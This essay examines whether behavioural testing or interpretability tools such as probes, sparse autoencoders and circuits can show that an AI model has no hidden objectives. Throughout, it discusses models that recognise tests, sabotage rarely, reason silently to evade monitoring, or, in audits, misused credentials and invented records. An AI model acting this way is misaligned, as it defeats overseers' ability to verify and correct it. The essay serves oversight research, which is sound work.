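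Past conduct also covers far fewer situations than the safety hypothesis does, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats tests and observations in narrower settings as proxies for behaviour in all the other situations a model might meet. If an unsafe model would behave exactly like a safe one in all of those narrower settings, for instance because it recognises them, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand clean results should not change a reviewer's opinion.

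Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and official guidelines increasingly presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and that behavioural tests cannot provide it. They do consider behavioural evidence sufficient for assessing limits on bias and whether a model has some capability.

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if the unsafe model never slips. Suppose instead that it visibly misbehaves in 1% of tests, independently each time. It then has a probability of $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$ of getting through 300 tests cleanly, and a clean record lowers a reviewer's probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 0.5%. Anthropic relies on slips of this kind when it argues that a strategically deceptive model would probably have had clumsier predecessors. But if a fifth of unsafe models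 never slip, while the rest slip at the 1% rate, the likelihood ratio for the same record is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.24$$

and the probability falls only to 2.6%. Further tests cannot push it below 2.2%, because by then the remaining risk comes entirely from models that never slip. Seth and Sankarapu are right about those models, but "cannot verify" is compatible with a large reduction in risk from the others.

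Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test rather than the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so behavioural results can keep some predictive value even when models recognise tests. OpenAI could check this because models encounter such warnings often enough in real use to allow a comparison, but nobody has a comparable record for rare, carefully timed sabotage.

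### Why "safe" is a theoretical term

People who distrust theoretical terms such as "the model represents this as a test" often treat "safe" as an ordinary description of conduct. But "safe", like "soluble" or "brittle", is a word for a disposition, and Carnap gave up trying to define such words by observations. The obvious definition of "soluble" is that if a thing is in water, it dissolves. Let $Wx$ mean that $x$ is in water, $Dx$ that it dissolves and $Sx$ that it is soluble:

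$$Sx \leftrightarrow (Wx \rightarrow Dx)$$

In standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if "soluble" means "dissolves if put in water", a wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water counts as soluble. Defining a safe model as one that does no sabotage if it judges itself unobserved creates the same problem. Any model that has never judged itself unobserved then counts as safe, even one that would commit sabotage if it thought it was unobserved but has so far suspected a test every time.

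In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap replaced such definitions with reduction sentences, which apply the word only where somebody has carried out the test:

$$Wx \rightarrow (Sx \leftrightarrow Dx)$$

"If a thing is in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves" is a reduction sentence for "soluble". It doesn't settle whether the burned match was soluble, because the match was never in water. Scientists can extend a word's meaning by adding reduction sentences for other tests, but they never fully specify that meaning.

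Two reduction sentences for the same word also make a claim about the world. Let $J$ mean that a model takes a simulated job and $G$ that it works honestly there. Let $A$ mean that it undergoes an audit, in which other AI agents look for ways to make it misbehave, and $N$ that they find none. A developer who treats both as tests of safety accepts

$$Jx \rightarrow (Sx \leftrightarrow Gx)$$

$$Ax \rightarrow (Sx \leftrightarrow Nx)$$

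Together these imply that any model which works honestly in the job will also pass the audit, should it have one:

$$(Jx \wedge Gx \wedge Ax) \rightarrow Nx$$

The claim no longer uses the word "safe", and it could easily be false. OpenAI runs audits of this kind, and its auditing agents have found models that used other people's credentials or invented replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company writes new ones. So anyone who treats several tests as signs of a single property called "safety" already has a small theory, and sometimes has to revise it.

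So the behavioural side cannot dismiss internal claims merely for being theoretical. Carnap's scheme also doesn't require a test to involve outward behaviour. A developer could add the reduction sentence that if somebody runs a certain probe, the model is safe if and only if the score stays low. That sentence might be false, and a critic will want to check it against the model's behaviour, which leads to the argument from calibration.

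A critic can also deny that a disposition is something inside a thing. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to have a disposition is not to be in a particular state. On his view, calling a glass brittle entitles us to infer that it will shatter if somebody hits it. David Armstrong replied that the glass must have some structure that makes it shatter, and identified the disposition with that structure. Researchers can leave this dispute unsettled for neural networks, because a network's weights and its input together determine how probable each output is. If a model would sabotage its work in some untested situation, something about its weights makes that so, and investigators can look for it, though they may not be able to recognise it.

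An example adapted from the philosopher C. B. Martin shows why someone who cares only about consequences should still look at a system's internals, and why looking may not be enough. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects when something touches a wire and switches the current on or off at that moment. Suppose a dishonest electrician installs one that cuts the current only when an inspector's tester touches the wire. The inspector always finds the wire dead, but the next person to touch it gets a shock. If the device cut the current for everyone, the wire would be harmless, and an inspector who cares only about consequences could ignore what was in the wall. Because it reacts only to testers, she needs to open the wall. If she finds a small box there, she still has to find out what it does, because a genuine safety switch might look much the same. Similarly, a researcher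 who finds that a model represents whether it is being tested still has to find out what the rest of the network does with that information.

### Calibration and thermometers

Researchers label the examples for a deception probe by what a model said or did, or by how it was trained, and they test the probe against labels of the same kind. A critic can conclude that the probe only summarises a behavioural record. On this view, the probe repeats what testers could have learned from behaviour in cases like those on record, and nobody has checked it in other cases.

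The history of the thermometer counts against this conclusion. People judged heat by touch long before they had thermometers, and nobody would have trusted a thermometer that fell whenever things felt hotter. Yet people soon used thermometers to correct touch. For example, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, because metal draws heat out of the hand faster. They also measured temperatures that no hand could bear. Thermometers were first checked against sensation, but they measure temperature, which is different from sensation, and they measure it better than touch does.

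However, they could not tell by touch which thermometer to believe. Suppose an instrument maker fills one glass tube with mercury and another with water, marks both at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divides the distance between the marks evenly. He has made the two thermometers agree at both marks. But when the mercury reads 50°C, the water reads only about 26°C, because water expands more per degree when it is hot. Just above freezing, water shrinks as it warms, so the water thermometer falls when it should rise. Agreement at the calibration points therefore does not guarantee agreement between them, let alone beyond them.

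In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature by comparing thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers continued to agree closely even when he varied the density of the air. Interpretability researchers can similarly train several probes on different sets of examples and check whether they agree on unfamiliar material. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong there, and researchers can learn this without observing any deception. Agreement proves less, since probes can share a mistake when their training examples share a style. Physicists also eventually had a theory of heat that explained why some thermometers were better than others, but interpretability has no comparable theory. Interpretability researchers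 must also consider that an AI system might benefit from appearing safe, which has no equivalent in measuring temperature.

So a measure that researchers calibrate on behaviour can reach beyond behaviour, but only if a bridge principle holds outside the conditions of calibration. In this case, the principle is that the detector's output still goes with the same internal state. Take a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% in the cases where researchers could check it. To keep the example simple, assume that a saboteur is always in the state the detector looks for. Let $k$ be the probability that the detector works equally well on saboteurs outside those cases. If it doesn't, suppose it fires on them only 10% of the time, as it does on harmless models. The likelihood ratio for a silent run is then

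$$\frac{0.1k + 0.9(1-k)}{0.9}$$

If the bridge principle certainly holds ($k = 1$), one silent run lowers the probability of sabotage from 10% to 1.2%. It falls only to 5.8% if $k$ is 0.5, and to 8.4% if $k$ is 0.2. Suppose the tester then runs the detector for months and it fires only at its background rate of 10%. This rules out a saboteur on which the detector works, but not one on which it fails. The likelihood ratio therefore settles at $1-k$, and for $k = 0.5$ the probability of sabotage never falls below 5.3%.

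The tester can learn something about $k$ without relying on behaviour, from comparisons like Regnault's and from studying why the detector responds as it does, but it would be hard to reach a high value without cases in which readings had predicted conduct. A critic may object that she still depends on behaviour, but his own method has an equivalent gap. He needs a bridge principle to infer conduct in real use from conduct in tests, and in the earlier example it failed for the fifth of unsafe models that never slip.

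In practice, how much the detector helps depends on whether the two principles fail for the same models. If the detector's failures are unrelated to whether a model slips, then only $0.5 \times 0.2 = 10\%$ of unsafe models would get past both a very long series of tests and the detector, and the probability of danger could fall to 1.1%. If the detector fails on every model that never slips, it cannot lower the 2.2% probability of danger that remains after unlimited behavioural testing. The second case is a real worry because a model that never slips is unlikely to resemble the crude examples researchers usually train their detectors on.

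### Convincing the people who decide

Ryan Greenblatt set out the argument from publicity in 2025 in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. Redwood Research is a non-profit that works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control. Greenblatt calls evidence "legible" if it can lead people outside a small circle of specialists to do something expensive, such as withdrawing a profitable model.

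Greenblatt imagines that researchers have trained an add-on to a model to report honestly what the model expects to happen. The add-on reports that a proposed action would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Even after hearing the explanation, humans cannot see what is wrong with the action. Greenblatt thinks this would not trigger a strong response, even if the method had excellent theoretical and empirical support. He thinks the same of a deception probe that fires more often when testers offer the model a fake chance to escape. In his view, evidence must "bottom out" in behaviour that many humans can understand in order to move people, and even that may not be enough.

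Greenblatt allows several exceptions. Internal methods can lead investigators to behavioural evidence, for example by helping them find an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. He warns that investigators must not search too hard, because enough effort may make any model look misaligned. The methods can also help people understand why an action is bad, or support one interpretation of a bad action over another, though he expects them to carry only minor or moderate weight there. Staff who believe the internal evidence can change how they supervise the model. Researchers can use a detector to find out which training methods remove misalignment, if the detector stays reliable when used this way. A company might also commit in advance to acting when a detector flags misalignment. In a footnote, he makes the most important concession, that internal evidence could suffice if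 it has fairly direct behavioural support. For example, people might be convinced if researchers could read a model's internal reasoning and the malign parts of it predicted the model's behaviour well.

Greenblatt's thesis is about what persuades people, not about what confirms a hypothesis. A finding can greatly raise the probability that a model is dangerous without persuading a company's board, and a vivid but atypical incident may persuade the board even though it is weak evidence. Greenblatt accepts that evidence can be strong without being persuasive when he lists what informed staff could do with evidence that nobody else believes.

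The thesis is plausible but not certain as a prediction about people. Doctors sometimes treat patients because of abnormal patterns in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, before any outward sign of a seizure. Patients accept this because such patterns have long been associated with later trouble. People might eventually trust a probe with a similar record, which is close to what Greenblatt allows in a footnote.

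The thesis is also about evidence of misalignment, and it does not fully apply to evidence of safety. Decision-makers may resist a probe score that would stop them from releasing a product, but they have no such motive to resist a score that lets them release it, so they may accept reassuring internal evidence too easily.

Another form of the publicity argument does concern confirmation. An outsider who cannot run a probe has only the developer's word for the result, and the developer may have made a mistake or tried twenty probes and reported the best. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproducibly check it, or if the evidence does not support it. They note that the most encouraging results on detecting deception depended on access to weights and activations, which outside evaluators mostly lack. The same probe result can therefore be strong evidence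 for the developer and weak evidence for everyone else. Unpublished behavioural tests have this weakness too, but anyone with an account can try to repeat a published test.

### Amodei, Nanda and the demand for reliability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a well-known case for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares testing a model for deceit through its outward behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. One may learn something from how they answer, but the method is obviously unreliable because deceit is what one is testing for. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, along with other flaws. Developers would use it together with training, as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. In 2025 he was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would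 reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

Amodei also disagrees with Greenblatt, at least by implication. He blames the polarised debate about deceptive AI partly on nobody being able to catch a model "red-handed" while it thinks deceitful thoughts, and he says this makes it hard to rally support for dealing with the danger. This suggests he expects internal evidence to persuade people where theoretical arguments have failed. He may also expect researchers to use internal findings to produce a behavioural demonstration, in which case his view is close to Greenblatt's.

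Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once accepted the argument that interpretability is the way to get highly reliable safeguards. He has since called it an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a strict standard applied to only one side of a comparison. Its proponents notice that a clever model can fake its behaviour, but assume that internal methods have no equally serious flaws. Those methods also make errors, even on models that aren't deceptive, partly because networks pack many concepts into the same neurons. Nanda doubts that either kind of method will be highly reliable (something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) for systems far more intelligent than people. He would combine imperfect methods instead, and values interpretability partly because it may fail in different cases from the others.

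He also thinks behavioural methods can be improved. For example, testers can edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested, or put the same question to many copies that cannot coordinate their answers.

Nanda's charge is fair against anyone who treats internal readings as certain. But behavioural and internal methods have somewhat different problems. If an unsafe model would pass every behavioural test people can run, scoring the tests better won't expose it. Its activations may still differ from a safe model's in a way that current tools miss and later ones could detect. That possibility is a reason to work on internal methods, but not to trust the existing ones.

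Nanda's team has since tied its work more closely to behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. It now measures progress by experiments on proxy tasks, smaller problems with checkable results that stand in for the real goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers trying to deal with evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model found that simple steering worked better than more complicated methods.

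This "pragmatic" view is a rule for choosing methods, under which researchers judge understanding by whether it is useful for something people can measure. A researcher can follow this rule without accepting that only behaviour counts, and can still treat a reading from a successful method as evidence about a model that has done nothing wrong. The view's weakness is that researchers must be able to check the answer to a proxy task, so success there does not show that the method works where they can't.

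Others object to the policy as a way of doing science. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises keeping the field's tools while judging success by a chosen downstream measure. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. That is a fair defence of basic research, but it doesn't support a safety claim made today, because a developer can't cite understanding that nobody has yet.

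### When models write down less of their reasoning

The case for relying on behaviour was strongest when models wrote out most of the reasoning they needed for hard problems, because written reasoning counts as behavioural evidence and testers could read a model's plan as well as observe its actions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team is increasingly worried about losing this evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has similarly reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model reasons silently, its activations can suggest things that its writing leaves out. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes sixteen evaluations of the older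 Claude Opus 4.6. In ten of them, a tool that translates activations into English indicated that the model recognised the test in more than 5% of cases, but in most of the sixteen the model hardly ever mentioned tests in writing.

Lindsey presents the trend as a reason to develop and use methods that read activations directly. The trend makes such methods more necessary, but not more accurate. It may also make them harder to validate, because researchers often check an internal reading against what the model wrote, and that check becomes less useful as models write less. Lindsey also says the team used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work, and now gives more weight to research that could help within about 18 months, including investigations of real incidents in which models attacked outside systems. This shift brings Anthropic closer to the DeepMind view than Amodei's essay suggests.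 The incident investigations fit one of Greenblatt's exceptions, since the bad behaviour is already public and the internal findings help to interpret it.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability is not mature enough to replace behavioural testing, and propose a trial of the two together. A developer would support a claim about its model with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that identifies the components responsible for the behaviour, and a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training. An outside body would set minimum standards in advance, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe, and would try to reproduce each result while the weights stayed in a secure computing environment. Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to be that this plan may replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. A result may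 be reproducible even though the probe or component plays no role in safety, and a developer might train a model to produce readings that look good. They hope that independent kinds of evidence will rarely mislead in the same way. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers for more modest claims.

The trial has a limitation that they do not address in their replies. It admits only claims that the outside body can settle by testing a model on fresh prompts, such as the claim that the model refuses to help with biological weapons. Such testing cannot settle whether a model has a hidden objective that it would never reveal in a test, which is the kind of claim that led them to call behavioural assurance inadequate. The trial could show that internal evidence agrees with behaviour where both are available. To rely on internal evidence about hidden objectives, a reviewer would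 still have to assume that it remains reliable where she cannot check it against behaviour.

They say they would change their minds if ordinary testing began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release, or if probes and interventions proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling an aligned model from a sophisticated misaligned one. Researchers can make the second comparison only on models whose objectives they already know.

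## Are features and circuits stable enough to bear weight as evidence?

Seth and Sankarapu want an outside body to reproduce a developer's internal results. Anyone who reruns the developer's own probe will get the same scores, but a team that repeats the whole search on the same network may find different features. Psychologists faced a related problem because they couldn't check tests of intelligence or anxiety against a direct measurement. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a standard in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before surgery, fall after a sedative and have little to do with vocabulary. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure anxiety, the theory may be wrong, or somebody may have run the experiment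 badly, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

This standard requires three things of a finding about features or circuits. The finding should be repeatable, so that trivial changes to the procedure don't alter it. It should be unique, or at least agree on the point at issue with any rival that fits the data equally well. And its label should correctly describe what was measured. Repeatability alone doesn't show that the label is correct, just as a bathroom scale's consistent readings don't make it a measure of fitness.

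### Repeating the search

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two training runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting values. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features in no particular order, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall.

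They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions. For arrows of length 1, this is the sum of products from the cat example, so the cat direction (0.92, 0, 0.40) and the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) have a cosine of 0.74. They counted an entry as shared if its cosine with the same partner was at least 0.7 both for the direction that detects the entry and for the direction the entry adds to the reconstruction. Only 42% of entries were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, 30% were.

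Many of the unshared entries had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words, often foreign ones. The entries that were active least often tended to be ones that no other run had found, although many entries that were active more often were unshared too. A feature connected with sabotage might be active very rarely, which would probably make it harder to find consistently across runs.

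Suppose an auditor trains one autoencoder, looks for an entry about deception and finds none. If another run would have produced such an entry, and it was as reproducible as the average entry in Pythia, she had a 58% chance of missing it. Training more autoencoders helps less than it would if runs were independent. Paulo and Belrose trained nine, and about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. If each run had an independent 42% chance of finding a given entry, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.01$). So some entries turn up almost every time and others almost never.

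The second dictionary may still contain the information when an entry is missing, since it also has to reconstruct the activations and may spread the same content over several entries. Overlap also depends on the method. Autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the amounts ($\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$) agreed more than a newer kind that keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had found overlaps above 90%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. A developer can therefore still use an entry that has predicted behaviour well, even if no other run would have found it, but she can't infer from one dictionary that the model lacks a certain kind of feature.

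Circuits vary as well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched three language models for the circuits behind three simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the search again on each. To compare two circuits with sets of connections $E_1$ and $E_2$, they divided the number of connections in common by the number that appear in either:

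$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The average overlap was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share 14 or 15. Circuits from reworded prompts overlapped more, at 0.80.

Changing the settings of the search could have a much larger effect. In one Llama model, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for a task about naming a later year. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model about 20% of the time, so neither was clearly better. The two circuits had only three connections in common, an overlap of 0.086.

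Part of this variation is real, because even when the researchers computed a connection's effect exactly, it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. They note that a single correct circuit may still exist despite unstable results, since larger samples or better approximations might reduce the variation, and the circuit may have a stable core even if its other connections change. As a tentative minimum, they suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. A developer whose circuit falls short could still limit its claims to the connections that appear in nearly every resample.

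### Several explanations that fit equally well

More data won't help if several explanations fit the network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, a statistical term meaning that evidence of a given kind could settle which one is correct. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "A without B" and for "B without A" and accept either. Both methods always give the same answers, but they use different intermediate steps.

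The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. When the researchers tested its possible sub-networks, 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these circuits could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 different ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for places in the network that might carry it out. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted. In total, they found 159 placements in which changing the internal values had exactly the predicted effects.

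As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, which gives some hope for language models. But a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might disappear in large language models, but think that anyone who expects this should show why. Their totals overstate the disagreement, because circuits that differ by a single connection count as different. It is more troubling that two different algorithms fitted the same network.

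Having several explanations hardly matters for XOR, because they all give the right answer on all four inputs, so you can use any of them to predict the network's answers. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Rival explanations become a problem when they agree on the tested inputs but disagree elsewhere. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a test. One explanation is that its circuit refuses whenever a request is harmful. Another is that it refuses only when a request is harmful *and* the situation looks like a test. If every prompt looked like a test, both explanations fit the results perfectly, but they disagree about whether the model would refuse a harmful request in a situation that doesn't look like a test, as the safety hypothesis claims.

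When many explanations fit the data, a reviewer can limit herself to what they have in common. If a thousand circuits fit and all predict a refusal when the model classifies itself as unobserved, she doesn't need to know which is right. But if only 950 predict a refusal, she can't conclude that a refusal is 95% likely, because the number on each side depends on how finely somebody chose to distinguish the circuits. She needs an experiment that separates the two groups, such as suppressing the model's representation of tests while leaving the harmful request unchanged. Her conclusion also covers only the explanations somebody has thought of, and nobody can list every explanation that fits a large model.

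### Labels that fit random networks

The label on a repeatable entry may still be wrong. When a language model has written the label, researchers often test it by marking words in other texts and asking a language model to judge, from the label alone, which marked words activated the entry. The more accurate these judgments are, the higher the label's score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control that gave each word a new random code every time it occurred scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

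The labels in the random networks were often correct. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find an entry for "Tuesday" in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that entries in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if those layers held more abstract concepts. The result shows that the average label score can be high even when entries merely detect words, but not that trained networks lack meaningful features. To test the label "deception", a researcher should check that the entry is active in deceptive passages without words such as "lie" or "secret", and inactive in honest passages that contain them.

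The dead-salmon study belongs to the same family of warnings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, which forms of explanation they allow and how they count errors. They could then give an explanation $e$ a score:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

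Here $q$ is a question about the network, such as what it would output if somebody set a certain activation to zero, and $\mu$ is how often each question comes up. $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's actual answer, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The score is the average error. If several explanations tie for the lowest score, researchers should report all of them. They can't break the tie by asking fewer questions, because every explanation that answers the full list perfectly also answers the shorter one perfectly.

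They should also run the same analysis on networks where the explanation ought to fail, such as half-trained versions of the model or the randomised copies mentioned earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe is right 80% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the same kind of probe reaches between 70% and 74% on 20 randomised copies, at most 10 points of its accuracy, rather than 30, come from anything the network learned. Twenty copies are just enough to test for significance at the conventional 5% level, because if training made no difference, the probe would score higher on the real network than on all 20 copies only one time in 21, or 4.8% of the time.

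Such comparisons take little effort and should be routine, but each rules out only the alternative it was built to represent. Some researchers would choose the simplest of the remaining explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this preference as legitimate but points out that several explanations often tie for simplest. Realists, who think that a network runs one particular algorithm, face the same difficulty because they still need evidence to identify that algorithm.

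### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interventions are supposed to provide stronger evidence, because they test whether changing part of a network affects its output as a theory predicts. For example, a hypothesized algorithm for a four-item task might check whether the first two items match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. For the input A A B C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "no". A researcher then replaces the activations that supposedly record whether the first pair matches with those from a run on D E F F, where the first pair doesn't match. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change to "yes", because neither pair now matches and the two answers agree. The share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction is called its interchange-intervention accuracy.

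A variable in the algorithm seldom corresponds to a single neuron. Researchers therefore transform the activations with a reversible mapping, swap part of the result and transform it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, a network that solves a task matches *every* algorithm for that task perfectly. The proof makes some further assumptions:

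- The possible inputs form a list, possibly an endless one, as texts do.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be laid out in the same order as the network's layers.

The paper defends these assumptions as reasonable in practice, though the third may fail in theory for some language models. Roughly, the result holds because each layer's activations identify the input, so a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's intermediate steps itself and then insert whatever activations produce the required output. The mapping then implements the algorithm, whether or not the network does. This is a form of Newman's objection that still applies when the network is tested with interventions.

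Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice. In one task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and must name the recipient. With a complicated mapping, an algorithm that checks the order of the names matched randomly initialised Pythia models of every size almost perfectly, although these models could not do the task at all. The researchers measured accuracy on new examples, so the mappings had not simply memorised their training examples.

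Restricting the mapping prevents this. When the mapping could only rotate or reflect the activations, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters came close to a perfect match only after it had finished training. A match under this restriction is therefore informative, but the restriction assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. (Leaving the activations unchanged makes the stronger assumption that the network stores each variable in its own neurons.) There is evidence that networks don't always use straight directions. For example, Joshua Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle. A researcher who allows only straight directions may therefore miss variables that the network uses, but if she allows any mapping, she will find whatever she looks for. According to the paper, there is no apparent principled way to choose a restriction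 between these extremes.

The paper's own results suggest that reporting how complicated the mapping has to be would partly address the problem. In the same Pythia model, an eight-layer mapping gave a nearly perfect match from the start of training, but mappings of one or two layers did so only later. If a simple mapping works on the trained network and fails on random ones, the network, rather than the mapping, is probably doing much of the computation. This supports a claim that a model *does* use some variable much more than a claim that it has no representation of an opportunity for sabotage, since the search may have looked only for simple representations.

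### What each kind of study supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on causal inference, also examines the match between claims and evidence. It sorts interpretability studies by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates questions about correlation, about the effects of changes in general, and about what a change would have done in one particular case. Its running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

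| What the researcher does | What she may conclude | What she may not conclude yet |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that activations predict refusals | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changes the activations and measures refusals over a set of prompts | Changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new attacks |
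| Establishes what a change would have done for one prompt that got past the model's safeguards | In this run, the change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence of one kind is generally not enough to answer questions of the next kind. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions. In the refusal example, an earlier layer could affect both the refusals and the activations in a later layer. Those activations could then predict refusals perfectly, even though changing them might have no effect on refusals.

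By this standard, many published claims are too strong. A good label score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the feature affects anything. An ablation shows that removing a circuit changes the output on the tested prompts, but other circuits may pass the same test. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers who run these weaker studies to state what quantity they measured and which alternatives they could not exclude, not to give the studies up.

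They also regard claims about particular cases as largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for some of these claims. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without a change to its activations, and learn exactly what that change does, whereas a doctor who treats a patient can't find out how the same patient would have fared untreated. But the researcher doesn't know whether the change only stops the model from representing the prompt as a test or also makes it, say, less attentive to instructions. The difficulty is in the bridge principle that links the edit to the concept. A safety hypothesis also goes beyond all the rows of the table, so a developer has to argue that the relevant mechanism stays the same under untested conditions.

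### What an explanation leaves out

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A large model is too complex for anyone to describe completely, so an explanation that people can understand has to leave something out, possibly the rare cases in which the model is dangerous. Suppose a model sabotages its work on one prompt in 100,000, when several unusual conditions coincide. An explanation that ignores this behaviour can still be right about 99.999% of prompts. No existing explanation of a large model comes near that accuracy, so its score would look the same with or without the sabotage. Sparse autoencoders have this problem too, because they never reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the mechanism behind the dangerous behaviour could be in the part they miss.

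This is a strong argument against inferring that a model is safe because its known circuits look harmless. It is much weaker against evidence that a model is dangerous. If researchers find a component that makes a model cheat when its input suggests nobody is watching, and confirm this by switching the component on and off, their finding holds even if they can't explain the model's unrelated behavior.

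Behavioural tests also miss rare cases. A set of 300 tests drawn at random from ordinary prompts would have a 99.7% chance of missing that one-in-100,000 sabotage. Testers therefore concentrate on dangerous situations, and interpretability researchers can do the same by giving those situations more weight in $\mu$. They can also check how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations on each run. An unusually large error suggests that the explanation doesn't cover that case. A small error is only weak evidence that it does, because the check would miss a rare mechanism that combines familiar features in a new way.

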